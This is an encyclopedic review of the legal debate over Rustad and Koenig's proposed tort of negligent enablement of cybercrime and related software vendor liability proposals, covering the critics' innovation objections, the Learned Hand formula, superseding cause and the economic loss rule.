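# Reception and criticism of Michael Rustad's proposals for software developer liability

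## What Rustad and Koenig proposed, and Jennifer Chandler's parallel case, 2003 to 2007

Michael L. Rustad, a law professor at Suffolk University in Boston, and Thomas H. Koenig, a sociologist at Northeastern University, wrote a series of articles in the 2000s about who should pay for computer crime. Their central proposal, published in 2005, would allow the victim of a computer crime to sue the company whose carelessly made software let the criminal in. They named this civil claim negligent enablement of cybercrime.

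The claim falls under tort law, which lets an injured person recover money from whoever wrongfully caused the injury, even if the two never made a contract. Lawyers had argued about software and tort well before 2005. According to *Bad Code*, Lawfare's 2013 series on software liability, the argument first concerned malfunctions in embedded software that injured or killed people, then programs that people used to infringe copyright, and then, once cybercrime spread, mainly insecure code. Over that time, the people at risk came to include outsiders as well as a program's users. Someone who loses money to a hacker may never have bought, used or heard of the program at fault. Rustad and Koenig wanted to let that person sue someone other than the criminal, whom a victim can rarely trace.

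### Negligence, and what software licences took away

Their tort is a form of negligence, which means carelessness that causes harm. Scott (2008), in *Tort Liability for Vendors of Insecure Software*, set out what a plaintiff suing a vendor would have to prove. The vendor must have owed the plaintiff a duty of care and breached it by falling below the standard of a reasonably prudent company. The injury must be one that would not have happened without the breach, and the link between them must be close enough for the law to count, which lawyers call proximate cause. The plaintiff must also have suffered damage of a kind that courts compensate. Some writers prefer to start from product liability, which in its strict form requires no proof of carelessness. DFRLab's *Design Questions in the Software Liability Debate* (2024), a literature review from an Atlantic Council research lab, found that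 writers had long debated the two theories with little sign of consensus.

A bug is any flaw in a program, and a vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit, for instance to read, alter or block access to data. Vendors deal with vulnerabilities mainly by issuing patches, or replacement code, after the product has shipped. Patches can also introduce new bugs. Scott quotes a 1998 estimate that 7% of bug repairs were faulty, and that nearly half of the resulting new bugs could cripple a program or cause major errors.

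Buyers of a bad product would naturally look to contract law for a remedy, but it gave software buyers very little. American courts mostly treat software as goods under Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code, the model law on sales. Under Article 2, a sale carries implied promises of quality, but the seller may disclaim them, limit the remedy to repair or replacement, cap liability at the price paid, and exclude losses that follow from the defect, such as a ruined business. Scott found no reported decision that had unequivocally held a software vendor in breach of an express promise, partly because vendors avoided promising that a program would do anything in particular. In a 1991 case, Mesa, an office supply company, blamed defective software for its bankruptcy and claimed more than $2 million. A federal appeals court agreed that the disclaimers in the contract barred any recovery. Judges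 can refuse to enforce clauses they find unconscionable, or grossly unfair, but they are reluctant to do so in contracts between businesses.

All this concerns the buyer. A shopper whose card number is stolen from a store's computers usually has no contract with the store's software vendor. Scott called vendors' liability to such outsiders equally important but concentrated on buyers. Rustad and Koenig had made the outsiders their main concern.

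### The 2005 tort, element by element

Rustad and Koenig first set out their proposal in "The Tort of Negligent Enablement of Cybercrime", published in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* in 2005. In 2007, they summarized it in "Extending Learned Hand's Negligence Formula to Information Security Breaches" as a way to hold vendors accountable for defective products and services that "pave the way" for criminals.

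Duty is the difficult element to establish, because American courts had not recognised a general duty on vendors to secure their code. Rustad and Koenig built one from three existing bodies of law. The first was sales warranties, which supplied the idea that goods should be fit for their ordinary use. For networked software, that includes use on a network full of attackers. The second was the law of negligent product design, which already required manufacturers to take care in designing products as well as assembling them. The third was premises liability, under which the owner of a hotel or shopping mall may have to compensate a customer whom a criminal attacks there. Premises liability is the most useful for their purpose because it is the only one of the three under which a defendant can already be liable for a stranger's crime.

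Premises liability cases depend on how foreseeable the crime was. Defendants favour a "specific harm" rule, which limits the owner's duty to particular threats the owner knew about. In 2007 Rustad and Koenig pointed instead to a test the Tennessee Supreme Court had used, in which the court weighs the foreseeability and gravity of the crime against the burden of guarding against it. Under this test, news of attacks on similar companies would be enough to create a duty, whereas the specific harm rule would let a company ignore any danger it had not been specifically told about.

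In a 2006 article on trade secrets that Scott quotes, Rustad also listed what a court should consider before imposing a duty on the software industry. The list, adapted from a 1968 California case, includes the foreseeability of intrusions, how closely lax security is connected to the injury, the value of preventing future intrusions, and the cost and availability of both security measures and insurance. It also includes the burden on the industry and the consequences for the community, which is where the later objection about innovation fits. A judge would have to weigh these policy factors to decide whether a duty existed, and a vendor could win because some of them could favor vendors.

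On breach, the proposal concentrates on known vulnerabilities. In the 2006 version, a vendor is liable only if it "knew or should have known" of the flaw. Some such limit is attractive because, as Scott explains, anyone can foresee that a complex program will contain bugs, but nobody can foresee exactly which bugs or what they will do to a user or an outsider. A vendor loses that excuse once somebody has reported the flaw to it. "Should have known" also covers flaws that a careful vendor would have found by looking. Vendors generally distribute only machine-readable code, which even expert programmers can hardly read, so the vendor is in the best position to inspect the product. Even so, outsiders often found the flaws first. In 2003, one security specialist found a major hole in Microsoft's Passport service in about four minutes. A jury would probably think that Microsoft should have known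 about a flaw like that. A subtle error that nobody noticed for years would be a much harder case, and the phrase offers little help with it.

Causation and damage involve two doctrines that later writers treated at length. Under the doctrine of superseding cause, a later crime can relieve an earlier careless party of liability. The economic loss rule usually bars negligence claims for purely financial loss. A more practical problem is that vendors have often issued patches for the flaws they know about. Scott cites a 2000 article by William Arbaugh and colleagues, who thought, on anecdotal evidence, that known and patchable vulnerabilities caused most intrusions. If a company holding the victim's data never installed an available patch, the vendor is no longer the obvious careless party.

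In the 2007 article, Rustad and Koenig also answered several defences that a company would have. They wanted courts to strike down clauses that excuse poor data security, on grounds of public policy. They argued that a skydiver chooses the sport and can accept its risks in a waiver, but a consumer cannot bargain over the security of the computers that carry personal data. They also rejected industry custom as a defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a case about barges lost in a storm, Judge Learned Hand had held the owner of the tugs towing them liable for not having working radio receivers on board. The industry had not generally adopted such receivers, but Hand reasoned that a whole trade can lag behind. Rustad and Koenig applied the same reasoning to software vendors who follow inadequate industry practice. The victim's own carelessness would still count, since the Tennessee test allows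 a court to compare the fault of both sides.

### Service providers, trade secrets and data handlers

Rustad and Koenig wanted internet service providers, as well as vendors, to face liability. *Rebooting Cybertort Law* (2005) proposed a limited duty for providers to remove or block ongoing wrongdoing. The obstacle was Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects providers from liability as publishers and which, in Rustad and Koenig's view, the courts had stretched into immunity from all tort claims.

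Rustad's 2006 article again considered vendors and other data intermediaries, this time where the victim is a company that loses trade secrets. Rustad examined prosecutions under the federal Economic Espionage Act of 1996 up to August 2005. There were fewer than fifty, and prosecutors had not charged any outside hacker with stealing secrets by exploiting known software defects. Rustad saw this as a failure of public enforcement that private lawsuits could remedy. But the same study showed that the greatest threat came from employees and former employees, and better code does little to stop a thief who already has a password. Prosecuted cases probably over-represent the people who are easiest to catch, so we cannot tell from them how much theft occurs through faulty software.

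In the 2007 article, the defendant is the data handler, a company that holds other people's personal or financial data. Rustad and Koenig reported that lost laptops and other storage devices accounted for about a third of data thefts, a risk that depends more on the company's own habits than on its software supplier. They distinguished negligent enablement, where the handler's own failure leads to the theft, from negligent entrustment, where the handler passes the data to a contractor and fails to supervise it. Under their proposal, a business that had entrusted its data to a handler could sue both the handler and any software developer whose design defects enabled the crime.

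Their leading example was TJX, a retailer that disclosed in March 2007 that an intruder had compromised 45.6 million card numbers. They predicted that customers suing TJX would have "little difficulty" proving a duty of care. This is hard to reconcile with the article's abstract, which lists the absence of a judge-made duty to secure data among the obstacles that together made recovery impossible.

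Most of the cases Rustad and Koenig collected failed on a different requirement, that the plaintiff show a present injury. In one, Brazos Higher Education Services had warned about 550,000 customers that a thief had taken an employee's laptop containing unencrypted data. A customer sued but had no evidence that anyone had looked at the data, and the court dismissed the claim. Rustad and Koenig thought courts would have to treat the exposure of data as an injury in itself. They compared the cost of monitoring credit reports with the cost of medical tests after exposure to a toxic substance, which some courts allow people to recover before they fall ill. They acknowledged that courts were split on those medical claims too.

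### The Learned Hand formula

To decide how much security is enough, Rustad and Koenig turned to a second opinion by Judge Hand. In *United States v. Carroll Towing*, decided in 1947, a barge named the *Anna C* broke adrift from its moorings, struck a tanker and sank, with nobody aboard to limit the damage. Hand reasoned that the owner's duty to keep an attendant on board depended on the probability of a barge breaking away (P), the loss if it did (L) and the burden of the precaution (B). Leaving out a precaution is negligent when

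B < P × L

For data security, B is the cost of measures such as encryption, staff training and audits. P combines the probability that someone will obtain the data with the probability that a criminal will then misuse it. Misuse is more likely when an organised group breaks into a company's website for card numbers than when an ordinary burglar takes a laptop for the laptop itself, so the website break-in calls for stronger precautions. For L, Rustad and Koenig cited an estimate by the research firm Forrester that a breach cost between $90 and $305 per lost record.

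Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company holds 100,000 records and a precaution would remove a 5% yearly risk of losing them all. At $90 a record, L is $9 million and P × L is $450,000, so the company has a duty to take the precaution if it costs less than $450,000 a year. At $305 a record, the limit rises to $1.525 million. Rustad and Koenig also cited an estimate that encryption could cost as little as $6 per customer account, or $600,000 for 100,000 accounts. If that were a yearly expense, the company would have a duty to encrypt at $305 a record but not at $90.

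The outcome therefore changes within the range of a single published estimate, even if the 5% is accepted. Following a remark by Judge Richard Posner, Rustad and Koenig conceded that the formula is more useful for analysis than in practice, because precise data to fill it in rarely exist. They accepted that nobody had reliable figures on how often intrusions occur, and that audits, monitoring and outside consultants can be enormously expensive. They suggested that courts could instead take notice of the number of recent large breaches. That would establish that the danger is real, but a judge could not use it to work out a particular company's risk or how much a particular precaution would have reduced that risk.

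The article's estimates of L largely count what a breach costs the company itself, such as lost staff time, legal fees, call centres and departing customers. A company already has a reason to avoid those costs. The purpose of a negligence claim is to make it consider the harm to other people, and a figure of $90 a record does not measure the loss to a person whose identity is stolen.

### Chandler's plaintiff without a contract

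Jennifer Chandler, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, had proposed vendor liability slightly earlier, in response to a different kind of attack. Her 2004 article "Security in Cyberspace" concerned distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which an attacker uses many computers at once to overwhelm a website or network. The attacker often uses a botnet, a network of other people's infected computers that the attacker controls remotely. "Liability for Botnet Attacks", published in 2006, restated Chandler's proposal, under which the target of an attack would sue the vendor of "unreasonably insecure software" whose flaws the attacker had exploited to assemble the botnet.

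Chandler's choice of plaintiff, the target of an attack, avoids the licence problem. In *Information Security, Contract and Liability*, the text of a talk given in February 2006, Chandler (2009) observed that software buyers are usually bound by licence terms that exempt the vendor. The target is harmed without having agreed to any terms, and so does not need a judge to strike down the exempting clause, as Rustad and Koenig did whenever the victim had signed one. The drawback is that the plaintiff's relationship to the vendor is very distant. The vendor sold a program to one person, a criminal took over that person's computer, and the computer then helped to damage somebody else.

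Chandler's reason for accepting such a distant claim is economic. Attackers design botnet software to run quietly, because a computer owner who noticed it would remove it. The owner of an infected machine therefore loses little, and has little reason to pay for security or to demand it from vendors. Chandler likened such spending to barring the windows of a house so that a sniper cannot occupy it and shoot at the neighbours, who get most of the benefit. Chandler also described a criminal case in California over attacks that had been ordered for $1,000 and cost the victims more than $2 million.

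The word "unreasonably" makes this a negligence claim, so a vendor would be liable only for insecurity that reasonable care would have avoided. Rustad and Koenig used the Hand formula to determine how much care was reasonable. Chandler went beyond negligence in one situation, suggesting that the law should consider strict liability for vendors whose copy protection introduces new vulnerabilities. Sony had sold music CDs with copy-protection software that hid itself in the buyer's computer and gave malware a way in, and the first removal program Sony offered created another serious hole. Such software benefits the seller at the buyer's risk, so the usual argument that customers want features more than security does not apply.

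Chandler looked for a second defendant in response to one objection to the original lawsuit, that attackers do not build botnets through software flaws alone. People also open infected attachments and download infected files, and Chandler noted that several common families of botnet software spread by more than one method. Making vendors liable would leave those other routes open. The plaintiff would also have the awkward task of showing how many of the attacking machines had been taken over through one vendor's flaw.

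Chandler therefore considered a similar claim against the internet service providers that connect the infected computers. Providers could require subscribers to install patches, scan their machines for known infections and cut off those causing harm. Rustad and Koenig's article on service providers dealt with a different duty, to remove or block wrongful activity online. Chandler acknowledged that the duty she was considering would give providers more control over their customers' computers, and left open whether the gain in security would be worth it.

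## Would liability slow innovation or improve security? Responses from 2004 to 2024

Rustad and Koenig expected the threat of lawsuits to make vendors more careful. Critics of vendor liability argued that it would make vendors slower and more defensive, and that they would spend money on lawyers instead of engineers. This objection predates the 2005 article, and most critics who raised it were responding to other advocates of vendor liability.

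### Litigation and the year 2000 problem

In January 2004 the Mydoom e-mail virus spread through corporate computers, and commentators called for lawsuits against software companies. Neuburger and Garde (2004) answered them in *Information Security Vulnerabilities*, a paper for the Washington Legal Foundation, a policy group that favours free enterprise and judicial restraint. They wrote in March 2004, so they were responding to earlier advocates such as the security specialist Bruce Schneier, not to Rustad and Koenig.

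Neuburger and Garde's main example was the year 2000 problem. Older programs stored years as two digits, and engineers expected them to mistake 2000 for 1900. Law firms set up practice groups for the lawsuits they expected. Congress then passed the Y2K Act, which limited private suits, required plaintiffs to give notice before suing and encouraged out-of-court settlements. The date passed without significant failures, and few lawsuits followed. Neuburger and Garde suggested that companies had perhaps spent on repairs what they would otherwise have spent on litigation.

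The example is weak evidence about security. Everyone knew what the flaw was and when it would take effect, and no attacker was searching for new ones. The law firms' preparations also suggest companies had reason to fear lawsuits, and this fear may have encouraged the repairs.

Neuburger and Garde also objected that many computer owners leave known holes open after the vendor has issued a patch, and that customers might not pay for better security. Schneier had already addressed unpatched computers in 2003, in a passage he quoted again in *On Software Liabilities* (2024). He argued that the vendor, the attacker and the network's owner should share the liability, whereas existing law left the owner to bear the entire cost. Chandler's point about botnets answers the objection about customers, because owners may be reluctant to pay for security that mostly protects strangers even if it is worth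 the cost.

### Criminal penalties instead of civil suits

Brenner and Clarke (2005), in *Distributed Security*, agreed that people who leave computers open to criminals should face consequences, but they preferred criminal law to private lawsuits. They discussed civil liability in general, not Rustad and Koenig's tort, which appeared the same year. They argued that police react to individual crimes in particular places, whereas one person with automated tools can attack thousands of computers from another country, so the law should make computer users prevent crimes.

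To show why civil suits would not achieve this, Brenner and Clarke described a home user who takes no precautions and loses files or credit card details. The user has harmed only himself, so nobody has a reason to sue. The government could sue for punitive damages, but the user might be unable to pay, and in their view such a suit would be a weaker form of prosecution anyway. If a criminal then used the computer against someone else, Brenner and Clarke would treat the careless owner as an accomplice, or as guilty of a lesser offence of facilitating the crime.

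In that last situation, however, someone has a reason to sue. Rustad and Koenig's plaintiff, like Chandler's, is an injured outsider, and the defendant is usually a company that can pay, so the argument that civil law lacks a plaintiff does not apply to their proposals.

Brenner and Clarke also wanted individuals and small organisations to reach the internet only through licensed service providers, which would have to protect them. A provider can spread the cost of expert security over many subscribers. They conceded that licensing would leave fewer providers and could slow innovation, but pointed to financial services, where outside firms keep developing new products for licensed companies. Owners of websites and larger networks would have to carry insurance, though only enough to pay the criminal fines. They left the question of how to compensate victims to other writers.

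Brenner and Clarke proposed a strict liability regulatory offence for vendors, probably punishable only by fines. They thought negligence would not work because a vendor could plausibly say that nobody could have found the flaw before release. Vendors had argued that civil liability would discourage innovation by exposing them to thousands of private suits under conflicting standards. Brenner and Clarke answered that prosecutors would bring far fewer cases than private plaintiffs, especially if they followed the practice in environmental law and prosecuted only culpable conduct that caused significant harm. But this would leave enforcement to public officials, and Rustad had turned to private lawsuits because he thought public enforcement was failing. Brenner and Clarke were also inconsistent about vendors, since later in the article they called the regulation of software products "treacherous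 territory" and asked only that vendors disclose more about security.

### Strict liability and the careless user

Two economic analyses followed, both mainly about strict liability. Hylton (2007), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Immunity*, considered whether the seller of an operating system should pay for virus damage. Douglas Lichtman and Eric Posner had favoured strict liability, arguing that it would raise the price of insecure systems relative to secure ones. Hylton, whose research Microsoft helped fund, found the case for strict liability weak.

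Beard, Ford and colleagues examined the question by type of software in *Tort Liability for Software Developers* (2009), written for the Phoenix Center, a policy research organisation. They cited recent calls for liability, but not Rustad and Koenig's. They started from the principle that the law should place the cost of an accident on whoever can control the risk at reasonable expense. Sometimes only the manufacturer can do this. For example, a driver cannot inspect the code in a car's antilock brakes and may not know it exists. In other accidents the victim's conduct also matters, as when a computer owner lets antivirus software go out of date.

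Beard and colleagues separated "intrinsic" software, which is built into a product such as a car or a microwave oven, from "extrinsic" software, which people choose, install and maintain themselves. Strict liability may suit intrinsic software, but with extrinsic software it removes the user's reason to take care, because the vendor pays regardless of what the user does. They concluded that the law should usually take the user's negligence into account, and that a single rule for all software was probably a mistake.

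A negligence rule removes most of this objection. Suppose, using invented numbers, that installing an update costs a user $10 in time and lowers the expected loss by $50. If the vendor must compensate every loss in full, the user gains nothing by installing it. Under a negligence rule, the vendor pays only if it was careless, so a user whose vendor took proper care bears the loss and has a reason to install the update. Rustad and Koenig's version also lets a court reduce an award if the victim was careless.

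The analysis fits their typical victim badly in another way. Beard and colleagues observed that a buyer of extrinsic software can weigh its full price, including the accidents it may cause. A shopper whose card number is stolen from a store's computers did not choose the store's software and cannot update it. But the store can update it, so on the same principle it should often share the liability with the vendor.

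Beard and colleagues also warned that badly chosen rules could discourage innovation. They cited research crediting information technology with about two-thirds of the acceleration in American labour productivity between the first and second halves of the 1990s. The figure shows how much the economy could lose if liability slowed software development, but it is not evidence that it would.

### Why Warner and Sloan called the remedy unworkable

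Warner and Sloan (2012), a law professor and a computer scientist in Chicago, made the most direct challenge in *Vulnerable Software*. In a footnote, they listed Rustad and Koenig among the advocates of vendor liability, along with Chandler, Scott and Schneier. They accepted the advocates' explanation of the problem, that the market rewards the vendor who sells first and cheapest, but rejected vendor liability as "unworkable".

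Warner and Sloan judged negligence suits by whether they could create a market in which buyers demand carefully made software and vendors supply it. For that to happen, courts would first have to rule, in case after case, that ignoring one or another of the best development practices is negligent. Publicity would then have to persuade nearly all buyers to ask for software made using those practices, and vendors would have to respond. Warner and Sloan doubted every step. For example, they argued that a vendor would comply only if compliance cost less than the lawsuits it expected to lose. Their main argument was that courts would not make the initial rulings.

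The reason is the weight courts give to custom. A company can follow the usual practice of its industry and still be negligent, but according to Warner and Sloan, a plaintiff has difficulty overcoming evidence that the defendant did what everyone else does, and most software companies fell short of best practice. They thought the courts' attitude sensible because buyers would not pay extra for security, so a vendor that spent heavily on it could lose business to cheaper rivals. They expected the same result in product liability cases over defective design, and under any statute that required only "reasonable" care.

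Warner and Sloan saw two differences between software and the radios in *The T.J. Hooper*, the tugboat case Rustad and Koenig had relied on. A radio was cheap, so buying one did not put a tug owner at a disadvantage. The owner could also easily see that it cost less than the losses it would prevent. With software, experts disagree about which combination of practices is worth its cost. Warner and Sloan acknowledged a few decisions suggesting a duty to protect data, including one in Michigan against a labour union, but none treated failing to follow best practices as negligence.

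This argument is strong against expecting judges to reform software development as a whole, but weaker against Rustad and Koenig's tort, which concentrates on vulnerabilities the vendor knew or should have known about. When someone has reported a hole that the vendor can close cheaply, the comparison of cost and danger is much closer to the one about the radio. Warner and Sloan also judged negligence only by its effect on the market, but a successful lawsuit would compensate the plaintiff even if other vendors changed nothing.

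### A statute to change what buyers expect

Warner and Sloan based their alternative on social norms. Someone who buys a water heater assumes, without studying its design, that it will not burst, because buyers in general insist on that and manufacturers who ignored them would lose sales. Warner and Sloan called this a coordination norm, a pattern people think they ought to follow as long as everyone else does, like driving on the right. In their view, software buyers had settled into a bad norm of accepting programs full of vulnerabilities. One buyer who asks for something better has no influence on vendors, so the norm persists even among people who understand the harm it does.

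Warner and Sloan proposed a statute that would list best practices for software development. A vendor would have to follow them or show that its own methods were reasonable. Warner and Sloan insisted on this flexibility because a rigid list would inhibit innovation. They said Congress could leave the details to a standards body, but worried that large software companies would then weaken the rules.

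The statute would also address buyers' inability to see how secure a program is. Without that information, buyers may not pay more for good products, and sellers may stop making them. If almost every vendor complied, buyers could safely assume that any program met the standard. Advertising and public campaigns, like those against smoking, would teach buyers to expect compliance. Eventually rival vendors and consumer groups would expose anyone who fell short, and the government would seldom have to enforce the law.

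Warner and Sloan described all this as a set of problems to solve. One is the same problem they found in negligence law. If experts cannot agree on which practices are worth their cost, the people drafting the list will face the same disagreement, and courts will still have to decide whether a vendor's alternative was reasonable. However, the statute would help plaintiffs in one important way, because the vendor would have to justify departing from best practice and could no longer win by pointing to what the rest of the industry does.

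### The 2005 forecast and the evidence on innovation

Rustad and Koenig warned in their 2005 article that uncontrolled cybercrime would create a "Wild West" and make it difficult to do business on the internet. In *Liability for Data Injuries* (2019), Kesan and Hayes concluded that this prediction was largely wrong, given the health of online commerce in 2018. They thought Rustad and Koenig had been right about the lack of trust between consumers and the companies that hold their data, which had led to a growing number of lawsuits over data breaches.

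Online commerce therefore did not need the new tort to survive. The losses may still have been unacceptable or fallen on the wrong people, and Kesan and Hayes wanted courts to recognise a duty to secure data. That duty would apply to companies that handle data, so it supports Rustad and Koenig's proposals for those companies more than their proposals for software vendors.

Kesan and Hayes also repeated a warning from Sasha Romanosky and colleagues that heavy use of litigation might have unintended consequences for innovation. Nobody in this debate, from Neuburger and Garde in 2004 to the writers of 2024, measured that effect, for instance by comparing vendors' new products before and after a change in the law. Nobody measured whether liability makes software more secure, either. They had little to study, since Hylton knew of no reported case that had made a software seller or service provider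 pay for a virus. The innovation objection is plausible, but it rests on economic reasoning and one example, the year 2000 problem.

### A minimum standard and a safe harbor

By 2024 the debate had moved to legislation, after a federal strategy called for vendor liability. In *Standards for Software Liability*, Dempsey (2024) tried to answer the complaint that vendors could not know in advance what the law required. Dempsey argued that the question "How buggy is too buggy?" arises whether one starts from warranty, negligence, product liability or certification.

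The answer combines a minimum standard, or floor, with a safe harbor. The floor would list flaws that software should never contain, such as a default password that the user cannot change, and a vendor would be liable for the harm if an attacker exploited one of them in its product. The safe harbor would protect any vendor that had followed specified best practices in development. A vendor covered by neither rule would have to defend its decisions in court and might win. The floor would settle in advance some of the questions that a jury would otherwise decide under Rustad and Koenig's phrase "should have known."

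DFRLab found that 34 of the 123 works in its survey endorsed written secure development standards as part of a liability system. It also noted that vendors learn their obligations sooner from written rules than from lawsuits that take years, but that a judge deciding case by case can keep up with changing practice and sometimes require more than the industry already does.

In *Incentives for Improving Software Security*, Lipner (2024) responded to Dempsey by name, but not to Rustad and Koenig. Lipner heads SAFECode, an industry nonprofit, and created Microsoft's process for secure development. He objected to the floor because most dangerous flaws are not features a vendor can simply leave out. Memory safety errors, which let a program read or write memory it should not, made up about 70% of reported vulnerabilities in major products. They arise from many kinds of small coding mistakes, and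 the tools for finding them missed some and raised false alarms about others. Software could meet a floor limited to flaws that every vendor can reliably avoid and still be very insecure.

Dempsey wanted detailed rules for the safe harbor and cited a 168-page version of Microsoft's process as a model. Lipner replied that the document listed 32 memory errors that one 2008 Microsoft tool could detect in two programming languages. The list was useful at the time but is of little use to a vendor with other tools or languages. Each vendor therefore needs its own detailed standard, and few outsiders are competent to judge it. Lipner predicted an "avalanche" of lawsuits in which plaintiffs would treat any remaining vulnerability as proof that the vendor had not earned protection. Even if most of the suits failed, vendors would spend money on lawyers and defensive paperwork that could have gone into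 security.

Schneier had already responded to the general argument from complexity. He pointed out that restaurants are liable for some cases of food poisoning even though they can't remove every risk of it, and that courts routinely divide responsibility for car accidents among drivers, manufacturers and others. These examples show that courts can handle complicated causes, but they do not answer Lipner's concern about the cost of defending cases that the vendor eventually wins. Neither side offered figures for that cost.

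Lipner preferred to extend an existing federal requirement that vendors selling to the government attest to secure development practices. Officials would audit only vendors whose products showed a suspicious pattern of flaws, which would require far fewer experts than certifying every vendor. All vendors would publish their development processes in detail so that customers and researchers could compare them. A vendor that attested falsely could lose its government contracts and face penalties for fraud, but the scheme would not compensate people whose data was stolen through its software.

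## Third-party crime and financial loss as legal obstacles, 2008 to 2025

A central aim of Rustad and Koenig's tort was to compensate victims, which Lipner's scheme would not do. But a judge who agreed with their aims would still have to deal with the established rules on intervening crimes (superseding cause) and purely financial loss (the economic loss rule). Scott applied both rules to insecure software in 2008, citing Rustad and Koenig.

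Suppose a store uses a payment program with a flaw that somebody has already reported to the vendor. An attacker uses the flaw to copy customers' card numbers and delete the store's sales records. One shopper spends several hundred dollars sorting out fraudulent charges, and the store loses business while it rebuilds its records. Both sue the vendor for negligence.

### Proving that the flaw caused the loss

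Courts use two tests of factual cause. The "but-for" test requires the plaintiff to show that the injury would not have happened without the defendant's carelessness. The "substantial factor" test requires only that the carelessness played a substantial part in causing the injury. Scott thought a vendor might escape liability under the first test, because a breach usually has several causes: the flaw, the attacker's decision to exploit it, and perhaps the user's failure to apply available security measures. Scott expected the plaintiff to succeed under the second test.

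A plaintiff can satisfy the but-for test even when the harm had several causes. If the attacker could not have broken in without the flaw, both the flaw and the attacker's decision to break in are but-for causes. The test is harder to meet when the attacker had another way in, such as a stolen password, because the theft might have happened anyway.

Finding the flaw that allowed a breach can also be hard. In *Saloomey v. Jeppesen* (1983), a federal appeals court held that wrong information in a navigation chart was the legal cause of a fatal plane crash. Scott contrasted that single, identifiable mistake with a security breach, where nobody may be able to say exactly what went wrong, especially in a long and complex program. The store and the shopper have an easier case than most because somebody had already reported the flaw.

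### When a crime ends the vendor's liability

The vendor can next argue that the attacker's crime was a superseding cause. As Scott explained, a crime generally ends an earlier careless party's liability unless the crime was "highly foreseeable". A vendor's general awareness of hackers might not meet this standard for a particular plaintiff's injury. But websites and blogs regularly report security flaws in named products, so Scott thought a plaintiff could argue that the vendor should have known about the flaw and the likely harm. In support, Scott cited Rustad and Koenig's statement that criminals will foreseeably discover and exploit known vulnerabilities in operating systems.

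Rustad and Koenig, however, wrote that such crimes are "reasonably foreseeable", which is a lower standard. The difference matters little if attackers are already using a published flaw and the vendor has done nothing, but it matters more if only the vendor and one researcher know about the flaw. Their focus on known vulnerabilities therefore weakens the defence without removing it.

The attacker's crime also affects whether the vendor owed a duty at all. Courts generally allow people to assume that others will not commit crimes. Scott quoted two reasons for this from *James v. Meow Media* (2002), a case against video game companies over a player's violence. The first is that criminal penalties deter most people, so a defendant need not normally anticipate a crime. The second is that making someone else pay would suggest that the criminal was not fully responsible. The first reason is weak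 for computer crime, since an attacker in another country may have little fear of punishment, but the second applies to hackers as much as to other criminals.

Some courts make an exception and impose a duty when the defendant has a "special relationship" with the victim, and others when the defendant has created a high risk of crime, for example by giving blasting caps to a child. Scott thought neither exception fitted an ordinary software sale. A contract alone does not create a special relationship, and the shopper has no contract with the vendor. This is a serious problem for Rustad and Koenig, who based the vendor's duty partly on the liability of hotels and shopping malls for attacks on their customers. The shopper may have a comparable relationship with the store, but not with the company that wrote the store's software.

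Scott also collected cases about products meant to keep criminals out. Courts had rejected claims over a tamper-resistant seal that a criminal defeated, an ignition lock that a car thief got around and a burglar alarm that malfunctioned. Scott still argued that vendors should owe a duty of care. The best support was a 2003 decision by New Hampshire's highest court, which recognised a duty where the defendant had created an unreasonable and foreseeable risk of crime.

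### Why courts refuse to compensate financial loss

Even if the store and the shopper overcome the superseding cause defence, the economic loss rule may still bar their claims, because their losses are largely financial. Musser's *Software Torts and Software Contracts* (2025) distinguished two reasons for the rule. Between strangers, it prevents unlimited liability, because one mistake can spread financial losses to a vast number of people. Between parties to a contract, it makes them rely on the terms they agreed about who bears which losses. In the example, the first reason applies to the shopper and the second to the store, so each needs a different argument against the rule.

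The rule affects software so much because most programs cannot physically hurt anyone. According to Musser, courts have allowed claims over a software flaw that made a heart monitor burn a patient's heart and a faulty computer chip that made a truck stall in an intersection. Vendors are nearly immune from liability when the loss is only financial.

In *Transport Corp. of America v. IBM* (1994), a customer sued in negligence and strict liability after a disk drive failed and it lost data and income. A plaintiff can normally recover for damage to property other than the defective product, but the federal appeals court treated the data as part of the computer system and rejected the claim.

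Scott gave two reasons why a hacked-software case is different. First, when a vendor supplies only software, the customer or someone else creates the data, so it should count as "other property". The Supreme Court had held in 1997 that items added to a product after its sale are separate from it. Second, an attacker destroys the data, and the software's flaw contributes only indirectly.

The second reason is risky for a plaintiff because the vendor can use it to argue superseding cause. The first is better, but the same appeals court had already ruled against it in *Rockport Pharmacy v. Digital Simplistics* (1995), where it treated data lost through a software problem as an ordinary commercial loss. Courts interpreting insurance policies have also disagreed about whether data is tangible property. A Minnesota court held in 1991 that data on a lost tape was, but a federal court in Virginia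 held in 2002 that computer data was not.

Even if courts accepted Scott's argument, it would help the store more than the shopper. The attacker deleted the store's records but only copied the shopper's card number, which still works until the bank cancels it. The argument therefore covers destroyed data much better than stolen data, but Rustad and Koenig were especially concerned with theft.

Scott also suggested that damage to a company's reputation might fall outside the rule. In 2005 a breach at CardSystems Solutions, a payment processor, exposed up to 40 million MasterCard accounts, and Visa and American Express then stopped using the company. This argument again helps businesses. A federal court had also rejected a claim for lost reputation after a computer failure in 1992.

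Scott conceded that the economic loss rule would continue to bar most claims over stolen or lost data, and that the rules on superseding cause might defeat many deserving claims. Scott suggested that the Federal Trade Commission could instead act against vendors for unfair business practices. In 2002 the agency had threatened Microsoft with fines of up to $11,000 per violation over its Passport service, and Microsoft reportedly invested $100 million in a security programme. Such action may change a vendor's behaviour, but fines do not compensate people whose data is lost or stolen.

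### Different rules in different states

The shopper's chances depend partly on where the case is heard, because states apply the economic loss rule differently. Musser cites a 2014 ruling in a nationwide class action over a data breach at the retailer Target. A federal court in Minnesota reviewed the rule in eleven states and found that in six it did not, on its face, bar the plaintiffs' claims.

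The court was deciding only whether the claims could proceed. Target was a data handler, not a software vendor, and its customers had dealt with it directly, so the ruling gives less support to a claim against a vendor they had never heard of.

The choice between negligence and product liability can also matter. In 2013, Florida's highest court limited the economic loss rule to product liability cases, which makes negligence the more promising claim there. Rustad and Koenig doubted product liability for a different reason. In a passage Scott quotes, they observed that defective products law was moving from strict liability towards negligence, and they thought courts following this trend were unlikely to extend product liability to software.

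### The dispute over enabling torts

Rustad and Koenig's tort belongs to a category that the law professor Robert Rabin named "enabling torts" in 1999. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law from the American Law Institute, took a similarly broad view. In 2009, Goldberg and Zipursky's *Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort* argued that Rabin and the Restatement's drafters had misdescribed the law by taking this view.

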